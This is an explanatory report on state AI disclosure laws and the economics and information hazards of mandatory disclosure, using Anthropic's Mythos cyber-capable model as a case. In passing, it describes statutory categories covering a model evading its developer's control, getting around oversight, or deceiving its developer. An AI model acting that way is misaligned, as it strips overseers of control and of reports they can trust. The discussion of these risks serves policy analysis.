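# Mandatory Disclosure by AI Developers: Accountability Tool and Information Hazard

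## What AI disclosure laws demand and why they are disputed

AI disclosure laws require the companies that build the most capable AI models to tell outsiders how they manage severe risks and what goes wrong. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws, and the European Union's AI Act contains similar duties. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, compares the three state laws. They cover developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models near the limit of current capability. The statutes define these as models whose training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train them) exceeds 10^26. Other rules deal with companies' lobbying or protect employees who speak out. Supporters hope disclosure will let people hold developers to account. Some opponents fear that the same information will help attackers and competitors.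 Others expect companies to meet the wording of the law without informing anyone or changing what they do.

Most of this dispute came up in a single case in April 2026. Anthropic found that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was very good at breaking into computers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reported that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 181 times, while an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so twice in several hundred attempts.

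An ability like that raises the question of whom a company should tell, how much, and when. Anthropic kept the model from the public but published a detailed system card, which reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards, according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026). It gave the model to more than 40 companies and organisations so that they could repair their software, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports. A company official said in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) that Anthropic had also briefed the Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main US agency for civilian cyber defence.

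Carlini and colleagues disclosed very little about the flaws themselves because more than 99% of them were still unpatched. They conceded that this made some of their claims hard to check. As a partial remedy, they published cryptographic hashes of the withheld documents. A hash is a short string computed from a document. Once the document is released, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text has not changed. They promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the affected party.

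In an update on the repair programme, Anthropic observed that the software industry's usual 90-day wait before publishing flaws makes them a lagging indicator of what AI models can do. So the public gets its best evidence of a model's danger some months late, when a stronger model may already exist.

California's law leaves much of this to the company's judgement. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that a developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a frontier model. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models inside the company. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes the confidential portal for these summaries, which are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. Neither requirement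 specifies how much detail a developer must give about a dangerous ability.

### What developers disclose, and to whom

"Disclosure" covers at least four subjects. A developer may have to describe its safety practices, usually in a safety framework, which lists the severe risks it tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. It may have to report its compute use, meaning how much computing power it uses and for what. It may have to report incidents, such as the theft of a model or a model's escape from human control. And it may have to declare what it spends on lobbying. Each requirement has to be judged separately, although people often argue about "transparency" as a whole. An incident report might help someone break into a computer, for example, whereas a lobbying register would not.

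Who receives a disclosure matters as much as what it covers. Public disclosure reaches everyone, including attackers, while confidential reporting goes to a regulator or a trusted reviewer such as an outside auditor. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) leans towards public disclosure, on the grounds that citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice a technology's harms and that governments have limited resources. It accepts that a government agency or a certified auditor may be the better recipient in some cases.

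The pool of trusted reviewers is small, though. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Scott Singer and eleven others, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, offers guidance on putting California's law into practice. Its contributor notes show that co-author Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, another co-author has joined Cal OES, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Cuéllar had also co-led the California Report. They did the work before they moved, and the moves are not evidence of bias. But a state that relies on independent experts will be hiring from the same few hundred people as the companies those experts are supposed to check.

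### From publication to changed conduct

Publishing a document does not by itself make a model safer. Bommasani and colleagues call transparency "an instrumental, rather than terminal, goal". For disclosure to work, someone must read and understand the information a company releases. That reader, or someone the reader alerts, must then respond with a fine, a lawsuit, a news story, a cancelled contract or a new law that leads the company to change what it does.

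A chain like this can be weak even if every link looks fairly strong. As an illustration, if each of the four links held 80% of the time and they failed independently, the whole chain would hold about 41% of the time (0.8^4). Real links depend on each other, which probably makes the chain weaker. For example, a company that expects no competent reader has little reason to write a useful report.

Disclosure cannot make developers accountable if they never release the information. Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which major developers averaged 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects on the world. Those scores predate the statutes, but the statutes also leave gaps. California, for example, lets developers redact passages from their published frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity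 or national security.

Disclosures can be hard to evaluate. CISA officials received a briefing on Mythos, but two sources told Axios that the agency did not have access to the model. A briefing conveys what the company believes about its product, and an agency that cannot run the model has no way to find out whether the company is right or what it overlooked.

How a government responds to a disclosure depends partly on things that no disclosure law controls. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reported that federal officials were reluctant to address the subject because of the administration's ongoing dispute with Anthropic. California's cybersecurity centre, part of the same emergency office that receives developers' confidential reports, issued a bulletin, Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), three weeks after the announcement, and dated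 the model's release a week later than Anthropic did. However, a bulletin for general circulation is poor evidence of when officials first knew or what else they did.

Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the act secures "disclosure of intentions", but that controlling catastrophic risk would require demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance. A developer can meet the act's planning requirements by publishing a weak plan and following it.

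Much of the optimistic case for disclosure rests on the idea that a company that knows it will have to publish may improve its practices before anyone reads what it discloses. Bommasani and colleagues predict such a "race to the top", provided that someone also verifies the disclosures, because outsiders could then see which companies had fallen behind their competitors. The experience of other industries is a better test of this prediction about incentives than anything in the California Report.

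### Information hazards

One concern about disclosure is that it achieves too little. Another is that it does damage. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He listed about thirty types, a few of which matter for AI disclosure.

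A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In the Mythos case, the attack code and the exact location of each unrepaired flaw were data hazards, and Anthropic withheld them. An idea hazard can arise without such details, because knowing that something is possible can be enough for a capable group to work out the rest. Bostrom's example is the atomic bomb. Anthropic's announcement carried some of this hazard, since rival laboratories and intelligence services could learn from it what a general-purpose model could now do.

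An attention hazard can arise even if all the facts are already public. An attacker faces an enormous number of possible lines of attack, and a document that lists the most potent ones shortens his search. Safety frameworks can create this hazard because they consist partly of expert opinion on how a model could do the most harm. Bostrom also warns that a clumsy attempt to hide an idea can draw attention to its value, so silence is not a sure remedy.

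Another risk is competitiveness hazard, in which a competitor grows stronger by learning something, even without ill will. For an AI developer, the sensitive information is competitive intelligence about its methods, plans and progress.

These types help separate three harms that people tend to conflate when they argue about AI disclosure. Harm through attackers falls on third parties and is a matter of public safety. Harm through rivals is also a matter of public safety if the rival is a hostile state, or if the leak speeds up a race in which developers cut back on testing. If one company only loses customers to another, the loss is commercial. Harm to a company's reputation, which Bostrom calls embarrassment hazard, gives the public no safety reason for secrecy, and the pressure it creates is often how disclosure is supposed to work.

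Fear of embarrassment can affect safety by making people less candid. Bostrom cites a study by Meade and Stasavage (2008) of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, where a new policy of publishing detailed transcripts seems to have stifled dissent and lowered the quality of debate. Safety staff who expect outsiders to read their memos might likewise write blander ones. This is a much stronger reason to keep some internal argument private than to keep test results private.

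Too much disclosure can also defeat its own purpose. Bostrom's information-burying hazard is the risk that irrelevant material makes relevant material harder to find, and he mentions defence lawyers who answer a subpoena with a mountain of archives. Readers could likewise miss the relevant parts of a 200-page report even if it omits nothing.

Bostrom did not estimate how common or serious these hazards are, or weigh them against the benefits of openness. He also cautioned that policies restricting information have often served special interests. A company that cites an information hazard has therefore identified a possible harm, but it still has to show that the harm is large and would fall on others.

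### How promises became statutes

Governments first asked developers to disclose voluntarily. The commitments that the Biden administration and the G7 governments obtained in 2023 called for public transparency reports. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which added that trusted actors, including a developer's home government, should receive more detail than the public. The idea of giving different audiences different information therefore predates all of the laws. Cal OES says it was necessary to go further because some developers published frameworks, but not all developers reported consistently or fully enough.

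California's first attempt at a statute, SB 1047, went well beyond disclosure. The bill, introduced by State Senator Scott Wiener in February 2024, would have made developers liable when their models caused or materially enabled "critical harms", required them to build in a means of full shutdown, and required cloud computing providers to monitor what their customers were developing. In *The State of State AI Law*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025) say that much of the opposition arose from these provisions and from the bill's fixed threshold of 10^26 operations and $100 million in cost.

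Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted regulation to rest on empirical evidence about where the technology was heading. He also wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Despite his objection to targeting the largest models, the law he signed a year later still defines a frontier model by 10^26 operations, but it drops most of the burden on developers, including the liability.

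The California Report came out in between, in June 2025. Newsom had requested it in the month of the veto. In response to his demand for evidence, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", a term they took from an international scientific report. Early rules may be useless, and late ones may come after the damage. One way out is to make rules that produce evidence. They recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which the state draws on developers' expertise about their own models and has outsiders check the claims, with protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful events. They cited tobacco and oil companies, which had learned things from internal research that the public did not learn until much later, but added that they were not imputing the same motives to AI companies.

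The report is more candid about the drawbacks of transparency than advocates usually are. It lists concerns about privacy, security, trade secrets, freedom of expression (a duty to report may compel speech) and innovation. It also lists "transparency washing", the pursuit of transparency in place of substantive change. On security, the report argues that developers can safely publish general information about risks, especially risks that other models have already shown, but should handle specific vulnerabilities carefully and give advance notice to those who can repair them. Anthropic's handling of Mythos roughly followed this approach.

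They argue more broadly that the industry is so far from the best available trade-off that it could disclose much more while sacrificing little or nothing else. The low index scores support half of this claim by establishing that developers were publishing little in 2024, but they do not measure whether the unpublished information was harmless.

Senator Scott Wiener then rebuilt another bill, SB 53, around the report, announcing the change in July 2025 in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Legislators softened the bill before it passed. The California State Assembly's committee analysis from that September records that they cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for internally used models with confidential summaries to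 Cal OES.

The debate has since moved back towards heavier duties. On 18 November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommended state-set safety standards, mandatory independent testing, and state power to order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency. None of these proposals has been enacted, but the bill that the same governor vetoed two years earlier included both outside checks and a means of shutdown.

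### Why two different camps support the same laws

SB 53's sponsors were Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. The Secure AI Project is chiefly concerned with severe risks from AI, and Economic Security California Action with economic power. These concerns lead to similar demands because both start from the suspicion that developers know things outsiders need to know and have reasons to keep quiet about them. A published safety framework is useful both to people who fear a catastrophe and want warning of dangerous abilities while there is time to act, and to critics of corporate power who want to compare a company's promises with its conduct.

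Critics of corporate power and people worried mainly about catastrophe disagree about who should see the disclosures. The critics want them made public, because journalists, courts and voters cannot use a report that sits in a state office. People worried about catastrophe may prefer a frank confidential report to a bland public one, and may want attack methods and technical advances kept from general view. The Assembly's change to the internal-use assessments cost the critics a public record, but those worried about catastrophe could accept it if Cal OES has the staff to understand what it receives.

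The camps also prioritize different disclosures. Lobbying records are central for people worried about corporate influence and marginal for those worried about engineered pathogens, while roughly the reverse is true of compute use. They can also judge the same compromise differently. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that SB 53 had lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. A critic of corporate power would see that as an example of the problem, while someone who expects dangerous models within a few years might gladly accept the weaker law and try to strengthen it later.

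The companies' own support for disclosure laws makes the difference clearer. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported that OpenAI asked the state in August 2026 to amend the law "to expand safeguards". A developer's backing is mostly good news if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, since it makes a law easier to pass and perhaps easier to enforce. But if the aim is to restrain developers, their backing is a reason to reread the text for what it lets them withhold.

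## Formal models of disclosure and laboratory tests of them

In the simplest economic models of disclosure, companies hide nothing even when the law lets them. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that a seller whose claims buyers can check will voluntarily reveal even bad news. In his example, a seller offers a box of apples. Buyers can see that the box holds at most 100 and know that the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have gained by mentioning them. For the same reason, they should take "at least six" to mean exactly six.

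Suppose that AI developers are spread evenly over safety grades from 1 to 5, and that customers pay each developer an amount equal to the grade they expect it to have. If every developer is silent, customers expect the average grade, 3, so developers with grades of 4 and 5 gain by publishing theirs. The average among the silent then falls to 2, so developers with a grade of 3 publish as well, and then those with a grade of 2. Only developers with a grade of 1 stay silent, and everyone knows that silence means a grade of 1. Economists call this process unraveling.

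In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom reached the same result for what he called a persuasion game, in which an interested party chooses which facts to show a decision-maker. His examples include a regulated firm and its regulator. If communication costs nothing and the regulator can detect that the firm has withheld something, the regulator's best strategy is "extreme skepticism", assuming that the missing fact is very unfavourable. The firm's best response is to disclose everything.

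The low scores in the 2024 transparency index suggest that AI developers are not in this position. If they were, disclosure laws would add little beyond a ban on lying.

### What stops unraveling

Buyers have to be able to check the claims. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone with a scale can confirm, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist. A developer's statement about its training compute is more like the claim about the diamond's weight, at least for an auditor with access to the records, while a statement that its safeguards are "robust" is more like the doctor's claim. Even a precise result may not help if readers need years of training to understand it.

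When buyers can't check a product's quality, Grossman's remedy is for the seller to offer a warranty against something they can observe, such as a car breaking down. A seller who offers less than a full warranty then reveals doubts about the product. This could work for ordinary failures of AI products, but it works badly for catastrophes because a developer can't credibly promise to pay for damage that costs more than everything it owns.

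Disclosure may also be costly, and in 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia modelled this as a fixed cost. The higher the cost, the better the news has to be before a firm will release it, as *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarises. In the example of the five grades, suppose that publishing costs a developer 0.6. Starting from complete silence, unraveling then stops before it reaches developers with grades of 1 and 2, who stay quiet. At a cost of 1.2, those with a grade of 3 also stay quiet.

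For an AI developer, the main drawback of disclosure is probably that rivals could learn from a detailed account of its tests. Silence is therefore ambiguous, because a developer may withhold a good result to protect a valuable method, and one with a bad result can give the same excuse. A developer that considers only its own profit also ignores harm to other people, so it may publish too much when a document would help attackers but not competitors.

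Such costs can fall over time. Zhu, in the lecture slides *Verrecchia (1983)*, suggests that this could explain why firms delay some reports, because the threshold for releasing information drops as it becomes less useful to competitors. By the same logic, an AI developer would have more reason to publish a safety method once rivals have caught up with it.

Unraveling can also fail if outsiders don't know whether a company has anything to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, used this to explain why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the firm's share price but not its future earnings. He argued that investors can't tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news.

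Suppose that half of the developers in the example have never tested their models and so don't know their grades. A silent developer might be untested, with an expected grade of 3, or it might have tested its model and disliked the result. Developers that know they have a grade of 1 or 2 now stay silent, and customers value every silent developer at about 2.6. If 90% of developers have tested their models, only those with a grade of 1 hide their results, and customers value silent developers at only about 1.7.

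This model is perhaps the most useful of these for AI, because an outsider who finds no result for a dangerous ability in a system card often can't tell whether the developer tested for it. Requiring developers to list the tests they had run, even without the results, would remove much of that uncertainty and give attackers much less information than publishing the results would.

### How people read silence in the laboratory

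All of these models assume that readers draw the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a game. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a receiver or say nothing, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was high. If unraveling worked, receivers would treat silence as a 1, and senders would show every higher number.

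Senders showed the good numbers and withheld the bad ones. They predicted the receivers' guesses accurately on average, and those who expected more generous guesses withheld more. The senders were right to expect a gain from withholding, because many receivers were too trusting about the numbers they had not seen.

Receivers did better, however, with repeated feedback. This is a concern for AI because people who read a system card rarely learn what the developer left out, and the worst outcomes are too rare for anyone to learn from experience. But regulators and large corporate customers may be better readers than people in a laboratory, since they can ask follow-up questions and refuse to approve or buy a product until they get an answer. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the general public than about them.

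Disclosure can mislead readers even when the company hides nothing. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked people to estimate the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When the experimenters disclosed this conflict of interest, the advisers exaggerated more than when it stayed secret. Recipients discounted the advice, but not enough to make up for the extra exaggeration. The advisers may have expected a discount and tried to offset it, or they may have felt freer to exaggerate once recipients had been warned.

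A developer that grades its own model has a conflict of interest, and so does an evaluator that depends on the developer for work. Disclosing the conflict in a system card may do little good if readers don't know how far to discount the findings. The coin experiment lacked some of the restraints that developers face, such as a reputation to protect and the chance that someone will later check their claims. It still suggests that a law should try to remove a conflict, for example by having someone other than the developer choose the evaluator, before settling for disclosure.

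### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

The models so far take a company's knowledge as given. But AI developers decide how hard to look for dangerous abilities, and a duty to publish what they find affects that decision.

Suppose a test costs a developer 2 and has a 0.3 chance of finding a danger. A clean result is worth 10 to the developer because it reassures customers and officials, while disclosing a danger costs it 30. If the developer must publish whatever it finds, the expected return from testing is (0.7 × 10) − (0.3 × 30) − 2 = −4, so a developer that cares only about this return will not test. If it may hide a bad result without penalty, the expected return is (0.7 × 10) − 2 = 5, so the same developer will test.

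With these numbers, a developer under a mandate gains from testing only if the chance that its model is dangerous is below 0.2. The mandate therefore discourages testing by developers that suspect a problem, which are the ones that most need to test.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, modeled a general version of this problem in which each firm can pay to learn how much harm its product is likely to cause. They found that this knowledge is always worth more to the firm under voluntary disclosure than under mandatory disclosure, for two reasons. A firm that gets bad news can keep quiet and benefit from buyers' inability to tell it apart from firms that never looked. That same confusion hurts the firms that never looked, so they have more to gain from a good result they can publish. Under an enforceable mandate, silence means only that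 the firm doesn't know, and buyers treat it as average.

They concluded that either rule can be better for society, and they found no simple way to tell which. Voluntary disclosure helps in their model because more firms test and more good news comes out, so people buy safe products they would otherwise have avoided. This is a weak argument for letting AI developers hide their findings, because the public's main interest in tests for catastrophic abilities is in hearing the bad news, which a voluntary rule lets developers withhold. Private testing would still help if developers quietly repaired what they found, but the model doesn't include repairs.

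Shavell's (1994) earlier model, in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, is more favorable to mandates. In it, sellers who are allowed to stay silent spend too much on acquiring information, and requiring them to disclose it is socially desirable. Buyers, however, may need the freedom to stay silent. An AI developer is a seller, so the paper offers little support for developer secrecy. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* later weakened this conclusion by considering owners who know more than buyers even before they investigate. It finds that a mandate then no longer produces the best outcome. Developers are often in this position, since they have observed their AI system during training and may suspect what a formal test would find.

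An obvious solution is to make testing compulsory too. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if the government could regulate testing perfectly, it should also require disclosure, because firms could no longer avoid bad results by not testing. In the example, if developers must test before release, the developer can no longer skip the test and earn zero. It must choose between testing the model and not releasing it. If the release is worth 20 before the effects of the test, the developer expects 20 − 4 = 16 and goes ahead. If it is worth only 3, the developer does not release the model.

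The developer can still choose a bad test. Suppose it picks one that costs the same but catches only a third of dangers, and readers can't tell the difference. It finds a danger 10% of the time and reports a clean result 90% of the time, for an expected return of 9 − 3 − 2 = 4, compared with −4 for the good test. So a duty to test that sets no standard for the test's quality rewards developers for choosing one that misses dangers.

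Older product rules have similar gaps. Polinsky and Shavell mention that US bicycle makers had to test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers had to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not the toxicity of the smoke. Regulators knew far more about brakes and mattresses than anyone knows about testing a new AI model. An independent tester that chooses its own methods would help, as would requiring the developer to describe its test in enough detail for others to judge it.

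Liability also changes the calculation. If testing would let the developer avoid all the damages it would owe for an untested danger, testing under the mandate beats ignorance once those damages exceed about 13.3, because 0.3 × 13.3 is about 4. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, strict liability (under which a firm pays for harm even if it was careful) makes the choice between mandatory and voluntary disclosure irrelevant, because customers know they will be fully compensated and don't need to know the risk. That result doesn't carry over to AI catastrophes, where the victims may never have been customers and the company may be unable to pay.

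### When rivals learn each other's capabilities

Competitors also read what a developer publishes, and they may respond by cutting back on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race among several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

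A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. A large *μ* means capability affects who wins more than cutting corners does.

In one example, two teams with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2 have capabilities of 1.6 and 1.3. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *c*/(1 + *e*). The stronger team therefore chooses 0.8 and wins, with a 20% risk of disaster. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is the gap between the two capabilities divided by *e*, which is 0.3, and the risk of disaster rises to 70%. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the other team could overtake it by dropping all precautions.

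But if the weaker team's capability had been 0.4, publicity would have made the race safer. The gap would be 1.2, so the leader could take every precaution and still win, and the risk would be zero. With private information, the leader would not know the gap and would still run a 20% risk. The effect of publicity therefore depends on how often the teams are close in capability. The table gives the average risk of disaster over all possible pairs of capabilities, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

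| Two-team race | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Both capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

People often cite the paper for the claim that information makes races more dangerous. For disclosure, the relevant comparison is between the last two columns, and the result depends on the setting. Publicity is never safer in these examples when enmity is strong, but it is clearly safer when enmity is weaker and *μ* is small. No one should want complete ignorance as a policy, even though it looks best in the table, because a developer that doesn't know what its system can do has no good way to choose precautions. The formal model leaves out this problem.

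In the original model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, instead made the chance of winning depend on the size of the lead. They call the strength of this effect decisiveness, *m*. A team with a lead of 0.5 has about a 62% chance of winning when *m* = 1 and over 99% when *m* = 10.

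With this change, public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. In a simulated race with *μ* = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, the two were equally risky at about *m* = 6, and public information was safer below that. When luck plays a large part, cutting corners gains a team little, so close rivals have less reason to do it. Public information still stops weak teams from taking risks in the false belief that they might be close. Above *m* = 6, the added risk from close rivals cutting corners outweighed this benefit.

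They illustrate both effects with historical examples. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States, believing it was behind, sped up its own missile programme. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Credible information about Soviet weakness might have prevented some of this buildup. By contrast, the launch of the Sputnik satellite, also in 1957, intensified the space race by revealing that a rival was close. These cases make the model easier to understand but don't test it, since the researchers picked them to fit its categories.

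Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that decisiveness is hard to measure. They suggest that competitors will believe it is high when they expect fast and predictable progress, and low when research is uncertain. In 2023 they warned against hype about AI because experts thought transformative systems were decades away. Expected timelines have shortened considerably since then, which probably puts AI closer to the range where publishing capabilities is dangerous, though how close is a guess.

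In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas in reality a company in second or third place also trains and uses dangerous models. Letting the loser's choices affect the outcome in the model raised the risk of disaster whatever the teams knew about each other, partly because each team then got only part of the benefit of its own precautions. If teams knew only their own capabilities and enmity was below 1, the weakest teams took more precautions than in the basic model, but the moderately strong ones, which were more likely to win, took the most risk.

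Both models leave out factors that matter for disclosure laws. Teams can't spy on each other, make agreements or choose what to reveal, and no regulator punishes carelessness. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* objected to the assumption that safety always slows a team down, since a system may have to be safe in some respects to work at all. If so, competition would push developers towards the precautions that make a product reliable while still discouraging others.

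These models also cover only information about how capable each team is, which in practice would mean things like compute use, unreleased models and research progress. Safety frameworks, by contrast, mostly describe precautions, and a developer that learns its rival is being careful may feel less pressure to cut corners. A law could require developers to publish their precautions but report their compute only to a regulator, a combination that neither race model includes.

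## The California, New York and Illinois statutes

The three state laws make some information public and reserve some for officials, though not quite as the race models would suggest. Large developers must publish their precautions and send the state confidential summaries of the risks of using their models internally. None of the acts lists compute use as a required disclosure, although registering as a frontier developer reveals that a company has passed the compute threshold.

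California's law came first, and the other two states copied most of its wording. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced the original text with one close to California's, and the New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect on the same day, but some of its duties start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

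### Which developers the laws cover

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes fine-tuning and other later training, so a company can exceed the threshold by continuing to train an older model. A company that only uses or hosts someone else's model, or builds applications on it, is not a frontier developer, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

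A *large* frontier developer also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Including affiliates stops a rich parent company from escaping the law by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary. But revenue is a rough guide to danger, because a laboratory with billions in investment and little revenue would not count as large even if it had the most capable model.

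Most of the duties apply only to large developers, a distinction that summaries of the laws often blur. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), for example, described the RAISE Act as covering companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish a basic report on each new model.

| Duty | Who must comply | Who sees the result |
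|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | The public |
| Basic transparency report on each new model | All frontier developers | The public |
| Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments in that report | Large developers | The public |
| Summaries of risk assessments for internal use | Large developers | State officials |
| Critical safety incident reports | All frontier developers | State officials |
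| Registration (New York and Illinois) | Large developers | State officials, who publish a list of registered companies |
| Annual audit (Illinois, from 2028) | Large developers | The auditor sees unredacted material; officials and the public get a redacted report |

The civil penalties in all three acts apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer that conceals an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under any of them.

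Almost everything in the acts depends on the term "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information already publicly available in a similar form and losses in the value of a company's shares.

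The single-incident requirement excludes harm spread across many separate incidents. If a model helped thousands of unconnected fraudsters steal $2 billion in total, the losses would probably not count, because no single fraud came near the threshold. The acts also do not require developers to assess harms such as discrimination or damage to users' mental health.

### What developers must publish

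A large developer's framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides whether a model has dangerous abilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run it). The framework must also address the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. California and Illinois require the company to describe how it "approaches" each topic. New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, which gives officials there a better basis for rejecting a vague document. Illinois' framework requirement starts in 2028.

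The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

The transparency report accompanies each new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer has to give only its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. It does not have to disclose whether the model can help make a pathogen.

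In the report, a large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps the developer took under its framework. A system card can serve as the report if it contains all this. Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable, which should make companies easier to compare.

These additions partly solve the problem in Dye's model, where outsiders cannot tell whether a silent company has bad news or no news. A large developer that assessed a model for a catastrophic risk under its framework must at least summarise the assessment and the result. But the company decides what its framework requires it to assess, and it can combine several disappointing tests in one reassuring sentence.

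Developers may publish the report on the day of release, so the public may be able to use the model before anyone outside the company has read the report. The duty to publish applies when a developer makes a model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview was therefore probably a deployment under California's definition, even though the general public had no access. Developers do not have to publish a report for a model that stays entirely inside the company.

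### What only officials see

All three laws require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services in California, an office within the Department of Financial Services in New York, and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. Summaries are due every three months by default. California lets the developer specify another reasonable schedule. New York lets the developer request one, but the office must agree to it. Illinois also provides for its agency's agreement.

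Developers must summarise "any assessment" of the risks from internal use, so a developer that assesses them less often has less to send. The testing models in the previous section would predict this weakness. But a developer's framework must explain how it assesses those risks, so a company that promised regular assessments and then skipped them would break its own rules.

Incident reports have stricter deadlines. A critical safety incident is, broadly, a catastrophe, an injury caused by a stolen or uncontrolled model, or a model deceiving its developer in certain dangerous ways. California gives a developer 15 days from discovering the incident. New York gives it 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois also allows 72 hours from when the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, and requires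 the report to go to the attorney general as well as the agency.

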